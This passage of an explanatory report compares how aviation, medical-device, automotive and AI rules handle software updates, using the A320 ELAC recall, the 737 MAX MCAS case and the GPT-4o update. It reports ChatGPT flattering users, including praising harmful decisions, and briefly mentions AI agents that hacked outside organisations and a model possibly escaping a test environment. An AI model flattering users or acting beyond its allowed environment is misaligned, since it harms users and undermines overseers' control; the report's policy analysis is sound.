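To prevent this, a mechanic who installs a computer has to open its identification page in the cockpit and check both part numbers. The airline also has to report completed modifications to Airbus, which uses these reports to tailor each aircraft's manuals. The system depends on people following it, and Airbus' *Ensuring a Correct Aircraft Technical Configuration* mentions more than 30 cases in two years in which airlines dispatched aircraft with an unauthorised computer version. In a typical case, a mechanic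 replaced a broken computer with one that had the right hardware number but the wrong software already loaded.

### The A320 order of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancun to Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigators. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries and the crew diverted to Tampa. These figures come from the US investigators' account, as reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial archive.

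The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which helps control pitch and roll. The A320 has two. Investigators examined the JetBlue aircraft's computers at Thales, their manufacturer, while Airbus reviewed the design. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The problem affected one software version, L104. Airbus warned that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure.

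L104 seems to have been part of an effort to make the aircraft safer. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert sent to airlines, lists the modification that installed L104 under the title "Supporting Safety Beyond Standard Step 1".

Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA and the FAA made this legally binding the same day by issuing emergency airworthiness directives, which are orders to fix an unsafe aircraft. According to FLYER, EASA's order took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November, about 32 hours after Airbus signed its alert. After that, an airline could fly an affected aircraft only to reach a place where it could be fixed, on at most three flights and without passengers.

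The job was fairly simple on most aircraft. A mechanic checked each ELAC's part number, where 3945129118 identified L104. The mechanic then opened one computer's circuit breaker, uploaded L103+ to the other from a portable device, confirmed the new software's part number, and repeated the process for the remaining computer. Airbus allowed three hours of labour per aircraft and asked for a report within a week. Some aircraft couldn't load software on board and needed replacement computers. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) gave an early estimate of about 1,000 of these, which industry sources later revised down.

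By 1 December, three days after the alert, Airbus (2025) counted fewer than 100 aircraft still to fix out of about 6,000 that might have been affected. That was roughly half the A320 family then in service. The investigation before the order had taken much longer, 29 days from the JetBlue incident. (OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o after only four days.)

The airlines could move so fast because L103+ was already an approved version with its own part number. But Aaj News' *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025) reported that Airbus didn't have a full, up-to-date record of which aircraft used which software, because airlines' reports arrive late. The alert had no serial numbers, so airlines first had to work out which of their jets it covered. At least one large airline also ran short of the devices used to load the software.

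The US figures show why those records matter. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 American aircraft, but the agency estimated that only about 550 might need the fix. It put labour at $255 per aircraft, or about $140,000 in all, excluding parts. Cancelled flights probably cost far more.

The cause is still uncertain. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how a software update could make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. A high-energy particle can flip a 0 to a 1 in a chip's memory. Aircraft designers protect against this by having several computers check one another, and programmers can store three copies of important values so that two good copies outvote a corrupted one. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added a function without enough of either protection, but calls this a guess. EASA's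 *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". It also allows suitable versions other than L103+ and requires airlines to update the affected aircraft's flight manuals.

The normal approval process had therefore let through a software version that regulators later considered too dangerous to fly. They removed it before anyone died, but they acted on the Boeing 737 MAX only after fatal crashes.

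### How MCAS grew

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. When the nose was very high, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made it too easy for the pilot to pull the nose up further. To correct this, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

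Boeing first intended MCAS for rare, high-speed manoeuvres. It would act only if one sensor showed a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air while other instruments showed a strong acceleration, so a single false reading couldn't set it off. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed. It extended MCAS to cover this, and made three features of the design much more dangerous in combination:

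- MCAS no longer needed a strong acceleration, so one faulty angle sensor could trigger it. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.
- It could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before.
- If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS could act again a few seconds later. Two uncorrected movements could bring the stabiliser close to its limit.

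In its safety assessment, Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Its simulator tests included the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the confusing set of warnings that a failed angle sensor would set off at the same time. A US House committee later found that in an early simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

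### What the regulator and the pilots knew

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training told investigators they had not known. Boeing hadn't sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. An international panel of regulators had found in 2019 that Boeing never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, so the relevant information was scattered among documents and teams.

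Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS out of the training material. It had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX, and it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. That November he found in a simulator that MCAS also operated at low speed, and he wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. The FAA's 2017 training report didn't mention MCAS.

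In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the change either.

### The crashes and the grounding

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated angle-of-attack sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots, who had never heard of it, kept pulling the nose back up until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of causes, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, missing information in the manuals, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency.

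In early November the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement to the flight manual, while Boeing worked on new software. The order didn't name MCAS. In December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying because it assumed the procedure would protect them until the fix was ready.

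Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that it had played a central part but thought the report didn't adequately cover the crew's actions. The pilots had at first followed the new procedure and switched off the electric control of the stabiliser, but they were flying too fast to turn it back by hand.

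China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March and lifted its order just over 20 months later, on 18 November 2020. Boeing's revised MCAS compares readings from both angle sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, the requirement Boeing had tried to avoid.

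### What changed afterwards

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and to tell the agency when that information changes. They must explain, for example, how a system works if it can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The law would have covered both the original MCAS and the stronger version.

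The Act also requires the FAA to approve each company employee who signs off on designs on its behalf. The agency can't delegate certain decisions about critical systems until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2024 the FAA began requiring manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, which look for hazards continuously and not only when a manufacturer applies for a certificate.

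The rule on changed products, section 21.101, has proved harder to reform. Because the MAX was an amendment to the 1967 certificate, Boeing obtained an exception from parts of a newer rule on how an aircraft alerts its crew to faults. The international panel recommended that regulators consider how a change affects the whole aircraft, not just the parts it alters, and Congress told the FAA to review the changed-product rule. By August 2026, the FAA had amended it only once since the crashes, in February 2024, to add fuel efficiency requirements.

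## Would aviation's rules fit a service that changes every few weeks?

At the FAA's usual pace, OpenAI would have retired its main GPT-5 snapshot long before the agency approved any large change to it, so aviation's rules can't be adopted whole. But approving large changes is only one part of how aviation controls a design, and some other parts take days or hours.

### The two systems side by side

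| Control | In aviation | At AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed design | The approved type design, including safety-related software | The weights behind a pinned snapshot, but not the serving stack, and little in an app |
| Written requirements | Engineers trace code to requirements and requirements to tests | Partial: documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec |
| Classification of changes | Minor or major, with a legal definition | No shared definition |
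| Independent approval | The regulator approves major changes but delegates many of the findings | Normally the company decides, sometimes with advice from outside testers |
| Records of what is running where | Part numbers and airlines' reports | The provider can know, but customers see little more than a model name |
| Notice to operators | Airlines receive the update and install it themselves | Fairly good for retirements, patchy for changes under the same name |
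| Rollback | Return to an approved version | Fast, but only the provider can do it |

Aviation's rules on written requirements are the hardest to judge. OpenAI's Model Spec already ruled out flattery in April 2025, but no launch test measured it. Under DO-178C, engineers have to close such a gap between requirements and tests before approval. Nobody can trace a sentence of the Model Spec to particular weights the way an engineer can trace a requirement to lines of code. But developers can trace each sentence to a test, and doing so would have revealed that the flattery rule had none.

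An AI provider should have better records than Airbus, which depends on late reports from airlines, because the provider runs the machines itself or rents them. But Anthropic's routing fault still lasted a month, so having the logs doesn't guarantee that anyone checks them.

AI companies roll back updates much faster than airlines do, but aviation's process is stricter. EASA barred affected A320s from carrying passengers until airlines had fixed them. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running while it restored the older GPT-4o, so some users were still getting the faulty version during the rollback. The airlines also returned to software that had passed its approval tests, whereas nobody had tested either version of GPT-4o for sycophancy.

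### Was the GPT-4o update a minor change?

The table assesses whether the April update would count as a minor change under US aviation rules, based on what OpenAI knew before launch. A minor change must have no appreciable effect on anything that matters for airworthiness.

| Characteristic | Evidence before launch | Appreciable effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, balance, strength | None, since a model has no counterpart | Does not apply |
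| Reliability, read as correct answers | Good results in maths and coding | Probably |
| Operational characteristics, read as how the model behaves in use | New weights, a new reward signal, testers who thought it felt "slightly off" | Yes |
| Sycophancy | No launch test | Unknown |
| Safety of vulnerable users | Some tests on suicide and health | Unclear |

Under aviation's rules, the update would count as a major change even if no one had spotted the flattery. The test is whether a change has an appreciable effect, and a good effect counts. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, which is a claim to have changed its operational characteristics. The manufacturer also bears the burden of proving that a change is minor. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", but it had no measurements that could have proved this.

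But nearly every other update would also count as major. New weights can affect any answer, and so can one line in a system prompt, as xAI discovered with Grok. A test that puts a tone adjustment in the same class as a new model doesn't help anyone decide which changes need more scrutiny.

Sorting updates into minor and major would take an agreed list of characteristics, a way to measure each, and a threshold for an "appreciable" change. Aviation has had decades to work these out, and people still argue about borderline cases. For chat models, the classification would depend on what the list included. If it covered only maths, coding and refusals of dangerous requests, and allowed small improvements, OpenAI could have filed the April update as minor with good evidence. If it also covered sycophancy, the company would have had to run a test it lacked, and someone would have had to decide how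 large an increase in sycophancy was appreciable.

The choice of baseline also matters, because the version OpenAI's A/B test compared against was somewhat sycophantic too. Suppose a company allows any update that raises the share of flattering answers by less than three percentage points. Five updates that each add two points would all pass, and the model would end up ten points worse than the first release. The FAA's rule on cumulative effects guards against this, and an AI company could do the same by testing every update against the first release as well as the latest.

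### The case against copying aviation

A regulator can check an airliner against its design because people agree on what an airliner is for. But nobody has a complete list of the uses of a general-purpose model, which can sort insurance claims, write code and comfort people. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies drug regulation, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply applying drug-style approval to the most advanced models would be a poor fit, partly because the regulated "product" is hard to define. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had criticised the GPT-4 drift study, went further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that safety depends largely on the context of use. A marketer and a fraudster might request the same persuasive email, and the model has no information about which one is asking, so testing the model alone can't show whether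 it is safe.

Delaying an update can also do harm. If OpenAI's quick fix for the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna had needed even three months of review, customers such as Marlow would have had worse readings of their photographs throughout. Fixes for new jailbreaks are more urgent, since attackers can share a working prompt within hours. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules for medical AI could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber is a business lobby, but it says a framework could be miscalibrated "in either direction", which would include rules that are too loose.

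Aviation has a fast route for emergencies, as the A320 order showed, so it is easy to overstate the argument that its rules would cause delays. But that order returned airlines to old software. Boeing's new version of MCAS took far longer, and a defence against a new jailbreak is usually new as well.

The last objection is that AI companies can tolerate more mistakes than airlines because a bad model update, unlike a crash, can be reversed. OpenAI took about a day to replace the bad version of GPT-4o.

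### How much does a rollback undo?

The update had been out for four days, in an app with hundreds of millions of users, when OpenAI began to roll it back. Less obvious faults, such as the Claude Code bug, last longer. A rollback also changes only future answers, so it would not have helped anyone who had already stopped taking medication or put their savings into a bad business because ChatGPT praised the idea.

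In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued for more control before release and discussed licensing as one option for the most capable models. They focused mainly on severe risks to public safety, but two of their reasons apply to updates: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and misuse of a model is hard to prevent once people have access to it. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf addressed the problem of the missing specification. She proposed that developers define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, which automated driving calls an "operational design domain", and assess the risks within them.

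Khlaaf's proposal is more practical for Marlow than for OpenAI, because Marlow can list the kinds of claim its tool will handle, the three answers it may give and the consequences of each mistake. OpenAI can't do that for everything people type into ChatGPT. The objection about specifications is therefore strong against certifying a general-purpose model, but much weaker against controlling changes to a product built on one, which is the level at which medical regulators already work.

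### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, including AI that reads scans. Makers generally lock such software after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which discourages companies from retraining a model whenever they have better data.

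In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority for another route, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the product. After that, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August, and it recommends three parts, which the FDA's 2024 version defines in more detail:

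- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker plans.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce each one, including the pass marks, which it fixes in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

A plan can cover both manual changes and changes the software makes automatically as it learns, but its scope is limited. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of a separate draft for all devices, quotes the FDA as wanting "only a few, specific modifications" that the maker can verify. Many makers win clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, the 2024 text guards against gradual drift by requiring a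 comparison with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes later made under the plan.

The maker of Fibresolve, an AI tool that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, for example, updated its model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original product. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the old one for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The developers also compared the two versions' results within subgroups of patients, to check that a better average didn't hide a decline for some of them.

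Marlow doesn't need the FDA's permission, but it could write a similar plan for its claims tool. The planned change would be a switch to the provider's recommended successor, with small edits to the prompt. For the protocol, staff would first run the 2,000 old claims twice on the current model to see how many answers differ between runs. They might then accept the new model if no more than 40 claims beyond that number change queue and none of the known frauds moves to "pay". The impact assessment would cover longer waits for honest customers and missed frauds, and might commit staff to checking 50 claims a day by hand for the first fortnight. With this plan, staff would settle most disagreements before the retirement notice arrived.

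Most makers of medical AI haven't used these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of those 28 were in radiology. Medtech Insight, a trade publication, later put the total number of devices with plans at around 107, while *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 authorisations of AI products by June 2026. Some makers may not intend to change their models, and others may find it hard to predict their changes well enough. The idea is still spreading, and in 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

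A plan of this kind would have only partly suited the April GPT-4o update. OpenAI could have said in advance that it would retrain the model on user feedback and set pass marks for the result, but it would have had to think of sycophancy when it wrote them.

### When someone else changes the model

These plans assume that the company selling the product decides when its model changes. That assumption doesn't hold for a medical product built on a commercial API. On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026), and one of the 26 questions in its discussion paper is about changes made by the underlying model's developer.

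The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance, and proposes no change of policy, according to its web page. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes its ideas. One is to run a changed product through the same benchmarks it passed before authorisation. Another is a voluntary, confidential file in which a model developer would give the FDA information such as its commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. The FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make such a file useful.

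The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get through FDA review, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before release measures one frozen version, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. In 2024 it had suggested rerunning a test every night to catch a cloud provider that changed its model without warning. The consultancy would profit from lighter review, but its argument is sound for faults that show up in a test and weaker for slow or rare harm. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline, because it isn't a reportable event.

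Pinning a snapshot solves part of the problem for a device maker, but only until the provider retires the snapshot, which took eight weeks for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Software updates for cars

Carmakers also update products already in use, often overnight and over a mobile connection. UN Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021), in force since January 2021, covers the manufacturer's updating process as well as the vehicle. A carmaker must first show an approval authority that it has a proper system for managing updates. The authority then issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the rules.

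For each update, the manufacturer has to work through a fixed set of questions and keep the answers:

1. Which vehicles will receive the update, and is it compatible with the last known configuration of each?
2. Which other systems depend on the one being updated?
3. Does the update affect a system that regulators have approved, such as the brakes or steering?
4. Does it add, alter or enable a function that the vehicle didn't have at approval, and do the old test results still cover the vehicle?
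5. Has the update passed its own tests, and did the manufacturer seek approval for it?

Marlow would most like its provider to answer the fourth question. If a modification affects the vehicle's technical performance or the approval documents, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which can either accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for a new test report. The manufacturer can release other updates, such as a new map display, under its own process without waiting for the authority.

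The regulation also covers how software versions are identified. A manufacturer can give the software relevant to each approval an identification number, and must change the number when a modification leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port. The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software versions each number covers, with data for checking them, such as hashes. AI providers could copy this fairly easily by publishing a number that changes when the weights or safety filters change, but not when a request goes to a different machine. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` changed far too often to serve this purpose.

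Drivers must be able to learn about an update before it runs, including its purpose and any changes to how the vehicle functions. Afterwards, they must be able to find out whether it succeeded. OpenAI's release note of April 2025, which described "subtle changes", would have done little to meet the requirement to explain changes in function. A car must also be able to restore its old software, or enter a safe state, after an update fails or is interrupted, but the regulation doesn't give drivers a way to undo an update that installs correctly and makes the car worse.

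According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the rules have applied in the EU to some new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new types since July 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records the adoption of a revised version, and the amendments became binding on 4 June 2026 (UN, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a working-group paper interprets the revised text as requiring an identification number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses when it updates registered vehicles, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for the system concerned.

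### Releasing to a few users first

Software companies can limit the damage from a bad update without a regulator by using a staged or "canary" release. Engineers send the new version to perhaps 1% of users and compare errors, complaints and other measurements with everyone else's. If nothing looks wrong, they move to 10%, then 50%, then everyone. If a measurement crosses a limit set in advance, the system stops the release and returns those users to the old version.

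The security company CrowdStrike skipped this step on 19 July 2024, when it sent a faulty configuration file to its customers' Windows computers all at once, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The company already released its main program in stages and let customers stay a version behind, but it had treated configuration files as too minor for that. It afterwards promised to stage them as well. A system prompt is similarly small and quick to change, and a change to it can affect every user.

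If OpenAI had held the April update at 1% of users for four days, at most about 5 million people would have received it. With fewer users sharing screenshots, the public alarm might have come later. But if each person had sent ten messages, OpenAI would still have had 50 million to study. It later estimated that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, it could have compared the new version's replies with the old one's on about 5,000 such messages.

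But OpenAI's A/B test was already a small first stage, and its results encouraged the launch. Staging limits how many people a fault reaches while the company looks for it, but it can't help if the fault improves the measurements.

A shadow deployment tests a new version without showing users its answers. The new version receives copies of real requests, and graders compare its recorded answers with the live version's. The FDA's discussion paper lists this as one possible way to test medical AI. Graders with a sycophancy rubric would probably have caught much of the April flattery this way. They would have missed effects that build up over a long conversation, because users would still have been replying to the old version.

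### How aviation plans to treat machine learning

Aviation regulators face the reverse problem of fitting machine learning into standards such as DO-178C, which industry bodies wrote for conventional software.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which finishes learning before use and then stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. A learned system can go through something like the existing process, because engineers test the same version that flies and check any retrained version as a new one. Test results for a learning system describe it only as it was on the day of the test, so its safety would have to be checked continuously. The FAA plans to move step by step, gaining experience with lower-risk uses first.

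EASA draws nearly the same line. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but only if their training ends before they enter service. For these systems, EASA proposes "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from code to data. For example, a company building a camera system that finds the runway would define the conditions in which the system has to work, such as distances, light and weather. It would then show that its training and test data cover those conditions, check the trained model, and check it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, since the conversion can change the model's behaviour. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal based on this work.

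By this definition, most models served over an API are learned systems. GPT-4o's weights didn't change while people talked to it, and OpenAI replaced them in separate updates. Under aviation's logic, each update would count as a new version that needs testing before use, even when the name stayed the same. The second check, after conversion, would also apply to a provider that tests a model at full precision and then serves a quantized copy.

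The line between a fixed system and one that learns is less clear over a longer period. ChatGPT's users click thumbs-up, OpenAI trains on the clicks, and the next version goes back to the same users. Each version is fixed, but the service as a whole learns from its users every few weeks, and the decision to release a version is the only point at which anyone can check what the service has learned.

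## What do AI laws and company frameworks require when a model is updated?

AI laws in the European Union and California now cover updates to the most powerful models, and a similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. These laws largely let the company judge whether an update is big enough to matter. They also focus on extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a change in a chatbot's manner can fall outside them even if it reaches hundreds of millions of people.

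### The EU's idea of "the same model"

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do harm on a large scale. Its provider must then also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

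An update almost never creates a new model under these rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run and including everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. If a provider builds three versions on one pre-training run and sells them under three names, the Commission would regard them all as one model, along with any quantized copy.

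The provider therefore doesn't have to start again with each version, but it has to keep the technical documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously for as long as the model is in use. Although the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A different test applies when another company modifies the model. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, that company generally becomes responsible for a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, far more than Marlow would ever use for fine-tuning. The blog adds that some institutions have materially changed a model's abilities with fairly small training datasets, so compute is a poor guide to how much a model's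 behaviour has changed.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. GPT-4o went on sale in May 2024. If every later version of GPT-4o counts as the same model, the 2027 deadline would seem to apply even to an update made today.

### When a signatory has to test again

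The Act itself has little detail on retesting. The detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to write a Model Report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

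A signatory must update the report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined this explanation. One example in the code is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities (what it tends to do) through further post-training. The code also lists new tools and more computing power for each answer, so the rule can apply even when the weights don't change.

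If the company made the change deliberately and wants to release it, it has to finish the new report and a full risk assessment first. The assessment goes through these steps:

1. List the systemic risks the model could pose.
2. Analyse each one, including by testing the model.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and go back to the first step.

The company can reuse earlier results that still apply. Between full assessments, it also runs lighter tests, which can be automated. It chooses the trigger points for these tests, such as a certain amount of extra training or time, and justifies them in its safety framework.

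The rule for faults is looser. Anthropic didn't intend to send Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in 2025, so it couldn't have assessed that change beforehand. The code gives a company a "reasonable amount of time" after it discovers such a problem to update its report, and requires an update only if the problem undermines the company's case on systemic risk. A slight decline in a model's programming ability probably wouldn't undermine that case.

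For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. Exceptions include cases where the model hasn't changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month. The six-month rule is a backstop, since a new model can come out sooner. OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra in slightly less than six months.

### Who hears about it in Europe

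The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets access to an updated report within five business days of its completion. The office can allow up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and provides an interim version. The report must include a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the update. ChatGPT users asked for something similar in April 2025, but under the code the changelog goes to the regulator, and the company publishes a summary of the report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

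Customers who build products on a model have a stronger claim to information than people who chat with it. The Act entitles them to up-to-date documentation. The code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) extends this to "updated versions of the same model" and requires signatories to keep the earlier documentation. If Marlow operated in the EU, it could probably ask for these documents, which might help its staff work out what had changed. But a duty to keep documents current is weaker than a duty to warn customers, and Marlow would still have to notice that something was different.

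Signatories also have to file an incident report if they know or reasonably suspect that a model contributed to serious harm. The deadline is 10 days after they learn of the model's involvement in a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. These reports could reveal a bad update, but only after it had hurt someone.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

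The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to test for and reduce that risk. The office also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report its provider.

When asked on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the briefing, adds that the Commission wouldn't comment on which model versions were available in the EU. Anyone enforcing rules on updates needs to know this. The Commission may have the information and prefer not to discuss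 it, but the public doesn't have it.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The case may settle how far the Act applies before a model is released, but it has little to do with undisclosed updates to a model already on sale.

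The EU has delayed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026). The delay matters for model updates because this part of the Act defines a changed product more clearly. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The exception for planned changes resembles the FDA's change control plans for medical devices.

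### California leaves "substantially modified" to the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so an update can bring a model under the law. For example, a model originally trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations would be covered after further training that adds 0.2 × 10²⁶.

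The developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report, which can be a system card, covers details such as the release date, intended uses and general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators were involved.

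Under the law, whose text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, each large developer must publish a safety framework and explain in it how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so two companies could lawfully reach different answers about the same update. A company can also change its test later, as long as it publishes any material change to the framework within 30 days and gives a reason.

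California is unlikely to close this gap soon. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the state's attorney general write rules on some of the law's definitions, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. Its list includes "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but not "substantially modified."

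SB 53 doesn't set any tests either. A large developer must follow its own framework, so if it has promised there to run new tests after a certain kind of update, skipping them breaks the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the law gives companies some reason to avoid firm promises.

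A better definition already exists in another California law, AB 2013, which took effect on the same day as SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training data before they release or substantially modify a system. It defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, and it expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. The definition still depends on the word "materially", but a court could apply it.

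### New York could write a definition

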